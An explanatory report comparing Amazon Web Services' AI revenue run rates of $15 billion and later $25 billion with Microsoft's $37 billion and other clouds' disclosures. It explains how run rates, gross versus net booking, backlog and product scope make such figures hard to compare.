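# How AWS's $15 billion AI revenue run rate compares with what Microsoft, Google and other clouds disclose

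## How cloud companies earn and report AI revenue

Cloud companies rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS); Microsoft, whose cloud platform is Azure; and Google Cloud, a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three also sell artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put AWS's AI revenue at a run rate of more than $15 billion, the first such figure from the company and one investors had awaited for years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon cloud unit’s AI revenue run rate exceeds US$15 billion*. Microsoft's figure for the same quarter was $37 billion, and Google gave a growth rate but no dollar amount.

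These figures are not directly comparable because each company decides which products count as AI, and the companies sell somewhat different things.

### What the clouds sell as AI

The most basic product is rented hardware. AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the huge number of multiplications that a neural network needs. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Amazon designs its own, called Trainium, and Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs). Customers who rent accelerators get little beyond the machine and must supply their own models and engineers. Some pay by the hour, and others reserve capacity for years. The biggest renters are AI labs, the companies that train leading models, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

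Most businesses don't want to train a model or manage the chips it runs on, so cloud companies offer them model hosting. The cloud company runs a trained model on its own accelerators, the customer's software sends it requests, and the customer pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. AWS sells hosting through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry and Google through Vertex AI. The models often belong to other companies, sometimes competitors. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among recent additions to Bedrock.

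Finished applications are furthest from the hardware. An office worker who asks an assistant to summarize a meeting may not know which model writes the summary. The employer usually pays a monthly fee per user, or "seat". Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot to programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot to Word and Excel users. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists Gemini Enterprise and Gemini for Google Workspace among Google Cloud's applications, alongside its TPUs, GPUs and Vertex AI. In his April letter to shareholders, Jassy named Amazon's equivalents: Kiro for coding, Transform for moving old software to new systems, and Quick for everyday office tasks.

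All three companies sell hardware, hosting and applications, but in different proportions. Microsoft already had hundreds of millions of office software users when it began selling AI, whereas AWS has mostly sold computing to engineers. This difference distorted comparisons of cloud revenue well before AI. *The Haziness in Microsoft's Cloud Numbers* compared Microsoft's $91 billion of cloud revenue for the year to June 2022 with $72 billion for AWS. Microsoft's total included Office 365 and most of LinkedIn, while AWS had few applications to include. An AI total that includes office assistants has the same advantage over one made up mainly of chips and hosting.

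### Run rate

A run rate is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a year:

run rate = revenue in the period × number of such periods in a year

A run rate is a quarter's revenue multiplied by four, or a month's multiplied by twelve. AWS's total sales were $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which Amazon announced as a run rate of $169 billion.

A hypothetical cloud company earned $1 billion from AI between January and March and announced a run rate of $4 billion. But $300 million of the quarter's revenue came from one lab, which rented extra accelerators for a single large training job and then gave them back. The company earned $700 million from AI in each of the next three quarters, so its AI revenue for the year was $3.1 billion, well short of the announced run rate.

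Now suppose the quarter was ordinary and AI revenue grows by 25% every quarter. Revenue for the year comes to about $5.8 billion, so the $4 billion run rate was much too low as a forecast. It also overstated past revenue, since at that growth rate the company took in only about $3 billion over the twelve months to the end of March. A reader can't tell from the $4 billion alone which of these situations the company is in.

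Fast growth is the more common case in 2026. AWS's AI run rate passed $25 billion one quarter after the first announcement. Two run rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same quarter, and even then the companies may calculate them differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. When sales are rising, a short, recent period gives a higher run rate. If the invented company above grew steadily within the quarter and used March alone, it could announce about $4.3 billion instead of $4 billion. That difference is small compared with the gap between either number and what the company would go on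 to earn.

Run rates can be useful because last year's total is a poor guide to a business that has doubled since. However, Mills (2026) argues in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the measure suits young startups, and that investors in public companies will prefer actual revenue. Amazon and Microsoft leave the actual revenue of their AI businesses out of their accounts.

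### Why the accounts have no line for AI

Companies listed in the United States must publish revenue by segment, the divisions through which management runs the business. Amazon's annual report for 2025 lists three segments: North America, International and AWS (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft's are Productivity and Business Processes, which includes Office and LinkedIn; Intelligent Cloud, which includes Azure; and More Personal Computing, which includes Windows and Xbox. Alphabet reports Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets, a group of smaller ventures.

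Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't have separate AI segments, and no accounting rule defines AI revenue, so each company's AI revenue is included in its broader segments. AWS's total, for example, includes revenue from both GPU rentals and photo storage. Microsoft's AI revenue falls into more than one segment, since revenue from Azure's accelerators counts toward Intelligent Cloud and revenue from Copilot for Word and Excel is reported with Office.

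Publishing an AI figure is therefore voluntary, and the company decides what to include, how to calculate it and when to stop reporting it. Microsoft's earnings release for January to March (Microsoft, 2026) has tables on segments, cash flow and currency effects, but the AI run rate appears only in a quotation from the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Amazon put its first figure in Jassy's letter and its next in a quotation and a list of highlights. None of these documents lists the products the number covers. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors with these figures, but auditors do not sign off on them as they do on annual segment revenue.

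Estimates of AI revenue depend heavily on what is counted. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found published estimates for the whole AI market ranging from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The lower figure, which matches Microsoft's run rate by coincidence, comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which counts what businesses knowingly buy as AI. The higher figure comes from the research firm Gartner, which counts the full price of every product sold with an AI feature, including a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter. A cloud company's figure cannot vary that much, because its AI revenue cannot exceed its total revenue, but the company still has to make similar choices on a smaller scale. For example, if a customer stores data on AWS only so that a model can search it, AWS could reasonably count the storage fee as AI revenue or leave it out.

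Cloud revenue reporting had a similar history. Fortune (2016) noted that Amazon began to report AWS's results separately only in April 2015, nine years after launching its first cloud service, and that older technology companies were presenting their cloud businesses in the best possible light. A Reuters commentary (2025) compared the measures that AI companies devise themselves to "community-adjusted EBITDA", the profit measure that the office-rental company WeWork created before its collapse. The commentary also acknowledged that ordinary revenue accounting had never fully captured the cloud business, which has uneven contracts and upfront payments.

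### Gross and net booking

Model hosting adds another difficulty because two companies share the customer's payment. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a lab's model through a cloud, and the cloud company keeps $16 and passes $84 to the lab. A company that books the sale gross records the full $100 as revenue and the other company's share as an expense. A company that books it net records only its own share, so it reports less revenue but the same profit.

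The $16 is close to a real fee. Reuters obtained Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of what Reuters found, gives about $351 million in fees on roughly $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar of sales.

A company reports gross revenue if it is the principal, meaning it controls the service and is responsible to the customer for it, and net revenue if it is an agent that only arranges the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and books the full $100. OpenAI has booked only its share of certain partner sales, which Semafor put at 20 cents on the dollar. Neither company is necessarily wrong. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach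 different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

The method a company uses to count revenue can change the total substantially. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. Mills reported a month later that the figure was $50 billion under OpenAI's usual method, and that the extra $20 billion came from an attempt to restate its sales on Anthropic's basis for investors.

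The choice between gross and net booking affects a cloud company's revenue proportionally more than a lab's. If Anthropic switched to net booking, its revenue would fall by 6% to 10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios. The fees in the draft prospectus fit that range, at just under 8% of its 2025 revenue. On the same sale, the cloud company would book either $100 or $16. If the lab is the principal, the cloud company will ordinarily be the agent and book $16. Amazon already excludes from its revenue any amounts it collects on behalf of third parties, and Alphabet books app sales in its Google Play store net, as a service fee.

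Microsoft, by contrast, sold OpenAI's models on Azure and paid OpenAI 20% of the proceeds. The Information reported that a revised agreement no longer requires those payments. Two clouds could therefore host the same amount of customer work but report very different revenue from it. Adding labs' and clouds' revenue together can also count some spending twice. In the $100 example, a lab that books gross and a cloud company that books net report a combined $116.

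### Backlog and fiscal quarters

Cloud companies record revenue as they deliver the service. Backlog, which Microsoft calls commercial remaining performance obligation, is revenue under contract that the company has not yet earned. If a lab agrees to spend $10 billion on computing in equal parts over five years, the cloud company's backlog rises by $10 billion on the day of signing, but its revenue does not change. A year later, the company has earned $2 billion, and $8 billion remains in the backlog. Spending by customers who pay only for what they use, without a commitment, never enters the backlog.

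Microsoft reported a backlog of $627 billion at the end of March 2026, up 99% from a year earlier. On its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet reported a backlog of $240 billion for Google Cloud, more than three times the division's annual run rate. Like segment revenue, these totals combine AI with everything else customers have agreed to buy.

Amazon and Alphabet report by the calendar year, but Microsoft's fiscal year starts on July 1 and is numbered by the year it ends. Microsoft's quarters therefore cover the same months as Amazon's and Alphabet's but have different names.

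| Months | Calendar quarter | Microsoft's name |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| October to December 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| January to March 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| April to June 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 |
| July to September 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2027 |

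### The available evidence

Comparing the clouds' AI businesses requires combining several disclosures. Stated AI revenue is the most direct measure, but each company decides for itself what to count. Growth rates are less affected by these differences because they compare a company with itself, provided its definition stays the same. But growth rates don't measure size. A business that triples from $1 billion adds $2 billion, while one that grows 40% from $30 billion adds $12 billion.

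Reported segment revenue follows accounting rules, so a sudden acceleration is hard to fake, though some of it may come from products other than AI. Signed contracts give an indication of revenue in future years, provided that the customers can pay.

Usage figures are the least direct evidence of AI revenue. Companies publish counts of customers, tokens and paid seats. Alphabet, for example, had sold 8 million seats for Gemini Enterprise within four months of its launch. Jassy wrote that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all earlier years combined, but he didn't say how many. Even a token count wouldn't be enough to calculate revenue, because a token from a small model can cost a small fraction of one from a leading model.

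## What Amazon's $15 billion figure measures

Andy Jassy gave the figure on April 9, 2026, in his annual letter to Amazon's shareholders. In the section on AI, which Amazon (2026) also posted on its website, he wrote that AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its commercial launch. Three years into the AI wave, he wrote, "AWS's AI revenue run rate is over $15 billion in Q1 2026", which was nearly 260 times AWS's size at the same age and rising rapidly.

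Until then, Amazon had told investors how fast its AI revenue was growing but not how large it was. On its third-quarter 2024 results call, the company reported triple-digit growth in AI services, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). In his April 2025 letter, Jassy wrote that AI revenue was still growing at triple-digit percentages and had reached a "multi-billion-dollar annual revenue run rate". Both $2 billion and $9 billion fit that description. AWS as a whole had a run rate of about $117 billion at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether AI made up less than 2% of its revenue or nearly 8%.

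That vagueness did not help Amazon with investors. On its July 2025 results call, an analyst told Jassy that people on Wall Street thought AWS was falling behind in generative AI and losing share to its peers, and asked for his rebuttal (Fortune, 2025).

Amazon's shares rose after the April 2026 letter, but the rise doesn't show how much weight investors gave to the AI figure alone, because the letter contained other good news. The shares were up 1.5% before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg, and Parameter (2026) put the day's gain at 5.6%, the largest since October 31, 2025. In the letter, Jassy also gave a much higher figure for Amazon's chips business and wrote that customers had already committed to pay for a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was building. Amazon's plan to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 had alarmed investors in February, and GeekWire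 (2026) described the letter as a "data-heavy defense" of the company's biggest bets.

### From run rate to quarterly revenue

A run rate of $15 billion a year is $3.75 billion a quarter. Three weeks after the letter, Amazon (2026) reported AWS revenue of $37.6 billion for January to March, so AI made up about 10% of it. The Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg carried on the day of the letter also put the share at "roughly 10 per cent". Amazon had not yet published its first-quarter results, so Reuters divided the new AI figure by AWS's run rate for the previous quarter, $142 billion, which gives 10.6%. The two results are close only because AWS's total revenue grew modestly between the quarters.

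The $15 billion is an annualized run rate, but Jassy's wording, "$15 billion in Q1 2026", is easy to misread as three months of sales, which would have been 40% of AWS's revenue for the quarter. AWS also earned less than $15 billion from AI over the preceding year, when its AI business was still smaller.

The $3.75 billion figure assumes that Amazon based the AI run rate on the whole quarter, which Jassy did not confirm. The $150 billion run rate that he announced for all of AWS on April 29 is the quarter's revenue of $37.6 billion times four, so Amazon probably calculated the AI run rate the same way. If it instead based it on March alone, and AI revenue was growing as fast as it did in the following quarter, AWS earned about $3.2 billion from AI between January and March, or 8.5% of its revenue.

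Jassy said "over" $15 billion, so the true figure could also have been higher, such as $15.1 billion or $17 billion. He published the letter nine days after the quarter ended and repeated the threshold on the April 29 results call, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

### The comparison with early AWS

Jassy's division is correct, since $15 billion is about 259 times $58 million. But the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the two businesses started in very different circumstances. In its first three years, AWS had to find customers for an unfamiliar service. By the time ChatGPT launched in November 2022, AWS was taking in more than $70 billion a year. Its existing customers could start using AI there without finding a new supplier or moving their data.

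Jassy wrote that AWS has succeeded partly because customers want inference to run close to their other applications and data, since distance adds delay, and more of those applications and data are on AWS than anywhere else. This gives AWS an advantage over rivals, but it also means that much of the 260-fold difference reflects what AWS had built before the AI wave began. Amazon could also spend far more on new capacity in 2026 than it could when AWS was young.

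The starting date is also doubtful. SageMaker, the model-building service that Jassy listed first among AWS's AI products, dates from 2017, long before ChatGPT. If Amazon counts SageMaker in its AI revenue, part of the business was more than eight years old in early 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer a closer comparison, since most of their growth came during the same AI boom and neither had an established cloud business to build on. Jassy cited reports that each had a run rate approaching $30 billion, about twice AWS's AI figure. They sell different things from AWS, including subscriptions to their own assistants, and they pay cloud companies for computing. But their growth suggests that AWS's AI revenue rose quickly largely because the whole market did, so the 260-times figure is weak evidence of whether AWS was gaining on its competitors.

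On the October 29 results call, Jassy said that AI operating margins were improving rapidly and were "well ahead" of where AWS's core business had been at a similar stage, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. Because margins are percentages, the difference in size between AI now and AWS then matters less here. But AI still earned a lower margin than AWS's traditional cloud services, according to a Chinese-language summary of the call, 东方财富网's *亚马逊财报会* (2026). The $15 billion figure covers only revenue, and Jassy did not give the profit AWS made on it.

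### What counts as AI revenue

The letter doesn't list the products behind the figure. Jassy gave the most useful clue to its scope on the October call, when he said that inference accounted for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Millward. In translated remarks published by 东方财富网, Jassy added that inference's share was still rising and that training also brought in considerable revenue. The figure therefore covers both training and inference.

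The figure therefore very likely includes revenue from rented accelerators. Labs train models on AWS mainly by renting servers with Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs, so Amazon could hardly count training revenue without counting those rentals. The figure would then include the AI labs' spending too. But some of the labs' largest commitments had yet to produce revenue. OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which Amazon expected to start coming into use only in 2027.

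Readers cannot work out Bedrock's size from the October remark, because inference on AWS takes more than one form. It happens when a bank's software sends requests to Claude through Bedrock. It also happens when Anthropic rents Trainium servers to answer users of its own Claude app, but that revenue comes from renting out hardware. Jassy did not say how inference divides between the two.

Jassy did not say whether the AI figure counts Bedrock sales of other companies' models gross or net, which adds to the uncertainty about Bedrock. Amazon reported that "customer spend" on Bedrock grew by 170% from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If customers spent $1 billion in a quarter on another company's models and AWS kept 16% as a fee, AWS would record $1 billion under gross booking or $160 million under net booking. The $840 million difference is more than a fifth of the $3.75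 billion that AWS apparently earned from AI in the first quarter. Net booking seems likely for Anthropic's models, since Anthropic books those sales gross.

The figure probably includes Amazon's AI applications, such as Kiro and Quick, since Jassy named them in the letter among the reasons customers choose AWS for AI. On the April 29 call, he included Amazon Connect in a similar list of ready-made agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Connect is harder to classify because it is call center software that AWS sold for years before adding the current kind of AI. Amazon could count all of Connect's revenue as AI revenue, or only the charges for its AI features.

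Amazon is also a heavy user of its own AI services. In April 2025, Jassy wrote that the company was building more than 1,000 generative AI applications, for purposes including shopping and advertising, and he later spoke of Trainium's "external and internal customers". The $15 billion probably excludes this internal use. Sales between parts of Amazon don't count towards the company's total sales. Its three segments, including AWS, had first-quarter sales of $104.1 billion, $39.8 billion and $37.6 billion, which add up to the company's total of $181.5 billion. AWS's revenue therefore doesn't include charges to Amazon's shops or to Alexa, its voice assistant. If the AI figure is part of AWS's reported revenue, it doesn't include them either.

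### Other services that AI customers buy

The figure may also leave out a lot of revenue that AI generates for AWS. Jassy wrote that as customers use more AI, they "consume a lot of additional non-AI services". Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026) also noted that demand for AI raises sales of other AWS services.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent sends a customer's message to a model, which is clearly AI. It then looks up the order in a database, runs a short program to check the shop's rules, and stores a record of the decision. These last three steps use ordinary computing and storage. Jassy's phrase "non-AI services" suggests that Amazon leaves the charges for them out of AI revenue, although the shop would not have paid those charges without the agent.

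The amounts may be large. Agents rely heavily on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. Meta has agreed to use tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, for its work on agents. Jassy presented the deal as evidence that AI increases demand for more than GPUs. It is unclear whether Amazon will count Meta's payments as AI revenue.

In October, he described AWS as a cycle in which customers run inference on AWS because their applications and data are already there. Their AI work then uses more of AWS's basic services, and the added revenue pays for further improvements. In the remarks that 东方财富网 translated, he said revenue from core computing and storage was growing at its fastest rate in years.

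Some of that growth has causes other than AI. Companies were already moving their software to the cloud, and Jassy said in October that about 85% of global IT spending still went to customers' own premises. A retailer that moves its database to AWS and later adds an AI assistant would have paid for the database anyway. The $15 billion is probably less than AI adds to AWS's revenue, but Jassy's remarks give no basis for estimating the difference.

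### The chips run rate

In the same letter, Jassy also gave a run rate of more than $20 billion for Amazon's chips business, which consists of Trainium, Graviton and Nitro (a networking card for AWS's servers). Amazon earns money from these chips through Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS service that rents out servers, and does not sell the chips themselves.

Adding the AI and chip figures to get $35 billion a year would overstate the total, because AWS counts some of the same revenue in both. When a lab rents Trainium servers, its payment counts toward both AI and chip revenue. Other payments count toward only one. Jassy did not explain how much of a server's rent Amazon credits to the chips inside it.

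| What the customer pays for | AI revenue | Chips revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium servers to train a model | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia GPU servers to train a model | Yes | No, except perhaps a share for Nitro |
| Requests to a model that Bedrock runs on Trainium | Yes | Probably, in part |
| Graviton servers to run an online shop | No | Yes |

The combined total must be lower than $35 billion, because both figures include Trainium revenue, and higher than $20 billion, because the AI figure also includes revenue from renting out Nvidia GPUs. Knowing Trainium's share of the chips revenue would narrow the range, but Jassy gave one number for all three products. The overlap is probably substantial, since Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium.

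BNN Bloomberg overstated the growth of Amazon's chips business when it reported that the run rate had doubled from the $10 billion disclosed with fourth-quarter results. The earlier figure from Amazon (2026) covered only Trainium and Graviton, while the new one also includes Nitro. On the April 29 call, Jassy said the business grew nearly 40% from the previous quarter. If that rate applies to all three products, their combined run rate was already about $14 billion at the end of 2025. The other $4 billion or so of apparent growth would then have come from adding Nitro, or from Amazon describing a figure well above $10 billion as "over $10 billion."

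Jassy also wrote that if the chips business were a separate company and sold the chips it produced in 2026 to AWS and other customers, its run rate would be about $50 billion. This is so much higher than the actual figure because a chipmaker and a cloud company record revenue at different times. If a chip could be sold for $10,000 or rented out for $4,000 a year over five years, a chipmaker would record $10,000 on delivery, while AWS would record $4,000 in the first year and $20,000 in total. When production is growing fast, the chipmaker's method gives a much higher annual figure.

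The $50 billion figure is useful for comparing Amazon's chip production with that of companies like Nvidia, but it isn't cloud revenue and isn't comparable to Microsoft's or Google's AI revenue. Much of it would come from AWS buying chips from its parent company, and Amazon would record no revenue on those sales.

Some of this hypothetical chip business may become real. In April, Jassy wrote that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to other companies, and by October it planned to start selling Trainium at the end of 2027. The supply of silicon wafers limits how many chips Amazon can make, so AWS can't rent out any chip that Amazon sells. Selling brings in cash sooner than renting, which brings it in for years. Amazon will adjust the balance between selling and renting each year, according to 东方财富网.

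### The increase to $25 billion

Amazon (2026) next gave an AI figure in its second-quarter results, reporting that AWS's AI business had passed a $25 billion run rate and was growing at a triple-digit percentage rate year over year. That run rate equals $6.25 billion a quarter, or about 15% of AWS's second-quarter revenue of $42.2 billion.

If both run rates are taken at face value, AI revenue grew by two thirds in three months and accounted for about $2.5 billion of the $4.6 billion increase in AWS's total revenue between the two quarters. The true increase is uncertain because Amazon gave both run rates only as minimums. If the first-quarter figure was $18 billion and the second was just over $25 billion, growth was closer to 40%. Amazon could also have widened its definition of AI revenue between April and July, but other evidence points to real growth. For instance, Bedrock customers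 spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.

Growth this fast may not continue from quarter to quarter. Jassy wrote in April that AWS was short of capacity and was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. AI revenue therefore depends partly on when new data centers open, and 东方财富网's summary of the October call describes the capacity AWS adds each quarter as naturally uneven.

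Amazon also announced a run rate of more than $25 billion for its chips business in the second quarter. The match with its AI run rate is a coincidence. AI revenue had risen by about $10 billion a year and chips revenue by about $5 billion. If the true figures were close to the announced minimums, and revenue from Graviton and Nitro did not fall, Trainium accounted for at most half of the increase in AI revenue. The rest must have come from sources that Amazon doesn't count as chips revenue, such as renting out Nvidia GPUs or the fees it earns on other companies' models.

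Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter AWS revenue of $46.0 billion, a run rate of $184 billion. Jassy's remarks on AWS in the abridged translation of the October call contain no new dollar figure for AI revenue. He said that inference made up well over half of AI revenue, so if AI revenue was at least as high as in the second quarter, the run rate for inference was above $12.5 billion.

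## Microsoft's AI run rate beside Amazon's

Microsoft put a dollar figure on its AI business well before Amazon did. On its October 30, 2024 results call, Microsoft (2024) told investors that the business was on track to pass a run rate of $10 billion in the October to December quarter, faster than any other business in the company's history. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a run rate of more than $13 billion for that quarter, up 175% in a year. By January to March 2026, the quarter for which Amazon gave its $15 billion figure, Microsoft's run rate had passed $37 billion, up 123%.

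### From $13 billion to $37 billion

The growth rates can be used to make a rough estimate of the run rate a year before each announcement. Growth of 123% means the run rate is 2.23 times its former size, so $37 billion implies about $16.6 billion in January to March 2025. By the same method, $13 billion implies about $4.7 billion at the end of 2023.

| Calendar quarter | Microsoft's AI run rate | Growth over the year |
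|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | About $4.7 billion (calculated) | |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Over $13 billion | 175% |
| First quarter of 2025 | About $16.6 billion (calculated) | |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over $37 billion | 123% |

The run rate rose by about $8 billion during 2024 and by about $20 billion in the year to March 2026, even though its percentage growth slowed.

The calculated level for early 2025 is 28% above the figure for the quarter before, a large increase for three months. Part of the increase could come from a change in definition, if Microsoft was counting more products as AI by 2026 and recalculated the earlier year to match. But AI sales were also speeding up. AI services contributed 13 percentage points of Azure's growth in the last quarter of 2024 and 16 points in the next, according to Microsoft's *Intelligent Cloud*, a summary of that segment's results.

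### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft didn't list the products behind its AI run rate in October 2024, January 2025 or April 2026, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, partly described them in answers to analysts. In October 2024, she described the expected $10 billion as revenue "across inference and our apps". When an analyst asked on the January 2025 call why AI revenue had come in so far above expectations, she named Azure and Copilot as the biggest reasons, according to the transcript from Microsoft (2025). The figure therefore combines sales of computing and models with sales of finished software.

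At that time, most of Microsoft's AI revenue came from Azure. Hood reported that Azure's revenue had grown by 31%, with 13 points of that growth coming from AI services, and that AI services had grown by 157%. For every $100 of Azure revenue a year earlier, AI services had added $13. Since that was a 157% increase, AI services grew from about $8 to $21 while Azure as a whole grew from $100 to $131. AI was therefore about 16% of Azure's revenue.

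Azure took in about $75 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025, according to *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026), so its revenue in this quarter was probably around $18 billion. Sixteen percent of that, times four, gives a run rate of $11 billion to $12 billion, nearly 90% of Microsoft's $13 billion. Copilot for Word and Excel, which Microsoft reported outside Azure, was still a small part of the total.

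Renting out raw GPUs for training apparently contributed little to Microsoft's AI revenue in 2024. Nadella told analysts that the $10 billion was "all inference" and that Microsoft turned away customers who wanted GPUs to train models on. It had enough demand from businesses and its own Copilots, and he distrusted training demand from tech companies spending venture capital. Jassy says AWS, by contrast, earns considerable revenue from training.

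Nadella was still wary of such customers in October 2026. He said that a few customers buying a lot of capacity was "not a business", though Microsoft might sell them some if the price was right, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The $37 billion may include more rented hardware than the $10 billion did, but Microsoft hasn't said how much.

A much bigger uncertainty is whether the AI run rate includes what OpenAI pays Microsoft to train models and run ChatGPT on Azure. None of the three announcements makes this clear.

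It probably includes at least some of them. In January 2025, when explaining why Azure's AI growth had beaten expectations, Nadella named ChatGPT as one of the AI workloads on Azure. But OpenAI also develops its models on Azure, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that all the revenue came from inference. Either he was speaking imprecisely, or Microsoft left OpenAI's training out of the figure.

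Hood said in July 2026 that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue for the fiscal year came from customers other than "frontier model companies", meaning AI labs. The labs therefore paid Microsoft more than $21 billion. If Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate includes all of that, labs account for more than half of it. If it includes none, Microsoft's AI sales to other customers were about 2.5 times AWS's $15 billion AI run rate, which very likely includes sales to labs.

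Microsoft appears to treat the other services that AI customers buy much as Amazon does. Hood separates AI from non-AI services when she explains Azure's growth, and Nadella has described ordinary storage and databases as services underlying ChatGPT and Copilot. Microsoft probably leaves revenue from Cosmos DB, an Azure database, out of its AI figure, even though AI applications caused that revenue to grow by 50% in the year to March 2026.

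LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, sells AI agents that find and message job candidates. These agents had a run rate of more than $450 million in early 2026. Microsoft didn't say whether its AI run rate includes them, but they would make up only about 1% of the total.

Microsoft also didn't explain how it calculates the run rate. On the April 2026 call, Nadella spoke of "$37 billion ARR", which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, a narrower measure that leaves out one-time sales. He was probably using the abbreviation loosely, since Hood and the Microsoft earnings release called the figure a revenue run rate. If Microsoft multiplied March's AI revenue by twelve, its AI revenue for the quarter was about $8.7 billion, not the $9.25 billion you get by dividing $37 billion by four.

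### The same quarter at AWS

Microsoft disclosed an AI revenue run rate of $37 billion for January to March 2026, about 2.5 times Amazon's $15 billion. If both companies calculated the rate by multiplying the whole quarter's revenue by four, Microsoft earned $9.25 billion from AI in those three months and AWS earned $3.75 billion. Both companies gave only minimums, and this matters more for Amazon because its figure is smaller and rounder. If AWS's true run rate was $17 billion, Microsoft's was about 2.2 times as large.

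AI also made up a larger share of Microsoft's cloud business. The $9.25 billion is about 17% of the quarter's $54.5 billion in Microsoft Cloud revenue, whereas AI made up about 10% of AWS's revenue. Microsoft Cloud also includes Office subscriptions, which make AI's share look smaller.

A fairer comparison would exclude Copilot for office workers from Microsoft's AI revenue and compare the rest with the revenue of Intelligent Cloud, the segment that then contained Azure. Copilot for office workers brought in at most about $1.8 billion in the quarter, by the estimate explained below. Subtracting it leaves about $7.5 billion, or 21% of the segment's $34.7 billion in revenue, which is twice AI's share at AWS. This comparison is approximate because some of the $7.5 billion came from software in other segments, and Intelligent Cloud also included sales of software for customers' own servers.

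In April 2026, Hood said that Microsoft's AI margins were better than its margins had been during its earlier move to the cloud. Jassy later said much the same of AWS. Neither gave a profit figure, so the run rates can't show which company makes more profit from AI.

### Adjusting for Copilot

The clearest difference in scope is Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Amazon has no large base of office software users to sell an assistant to. On the April 2026 call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 20 million paid Copilot seats. At the original list price of $30 a month, they would bring in:

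20 million seats × $30 × 12 months = $7.2 billion a year

Subtracting that from $37 billion leaves about $30 billion, still twice Amazon's figure.

Copilot's actual run rate was probably below $7.2 billion. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, and the largest, the consulting firm Accenture, had more than 740,000 seats. Seat numbers were also rising quickly, so fewer than 20 million users were paying at the start of the quarter. If the average seat brought in $20 a month, Copilot's run rate would be $4.8 billion, leaving more than $32 billion of Microsoft's AI run rate from other sources.

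That remainder still includes other applications. The best known is GitHub Copilot, which nearly 140,000 organizations were using in April 2026. Microsoft also sells Security Copilot, AI agents for customer service, and an assistant that documents doctors' appointments. It gave no revenue figures for any of these on the call.

These products would have to earn $15 billion a year to bring the remaining $30 billion down to AWS's level. That is twice what 20 million office seats would bring in at full price. It seems unlikely, given that Nadella thought $450 million from LinkedIn's hiring agents was worth announcing. AWS's $15 billion probably also includes applications such as Kiro and Quick, so a fair comparison would subtract those too.

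Removing the full price of Copilot also removes too much. When an independent company runs an office assistant on AWS, it pays AWS for inference, and AWS can count that payment as AI revenue. Microsoft supplies Copilot's inference itself, and the $30 price includes that cost. If inference accounted for $10 of each seat, a third of the Copilot revenue in the calculation would be for something AWS also sells.

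Copilot also takes up some capacity that Microsoft could otherwise have used to earn AI revenue from Azure customers. Hood said in April that demand for Azure exceeded supply and that Microsoft had to divide new capacity among Azure customers, its own applications and research.

Whether each company books its model sales gross or net could matter more than Copilot. If Microsoft books its sales of OpenAI's models gross and AWS books its sales of Claude net, the same customer spending adds several times as much to Microsoft's figure as to AWS's.

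Microsoft's run rate also includes revenue from the labs. Subtracting Copilot's $7.2 billion and the labs' $21 billion would leave less than $9 billion. That remainder isn't comparable with AWS's $15 billion, which very likely includes an undisclosed amount from Anthropic, and the calculation mixes a full year's revenue with a run rate. Still, it shows that Microsoft's lead could depend heavily on a few very large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI alone accounted for about half of Azure's revenue growth in fiscal 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*.

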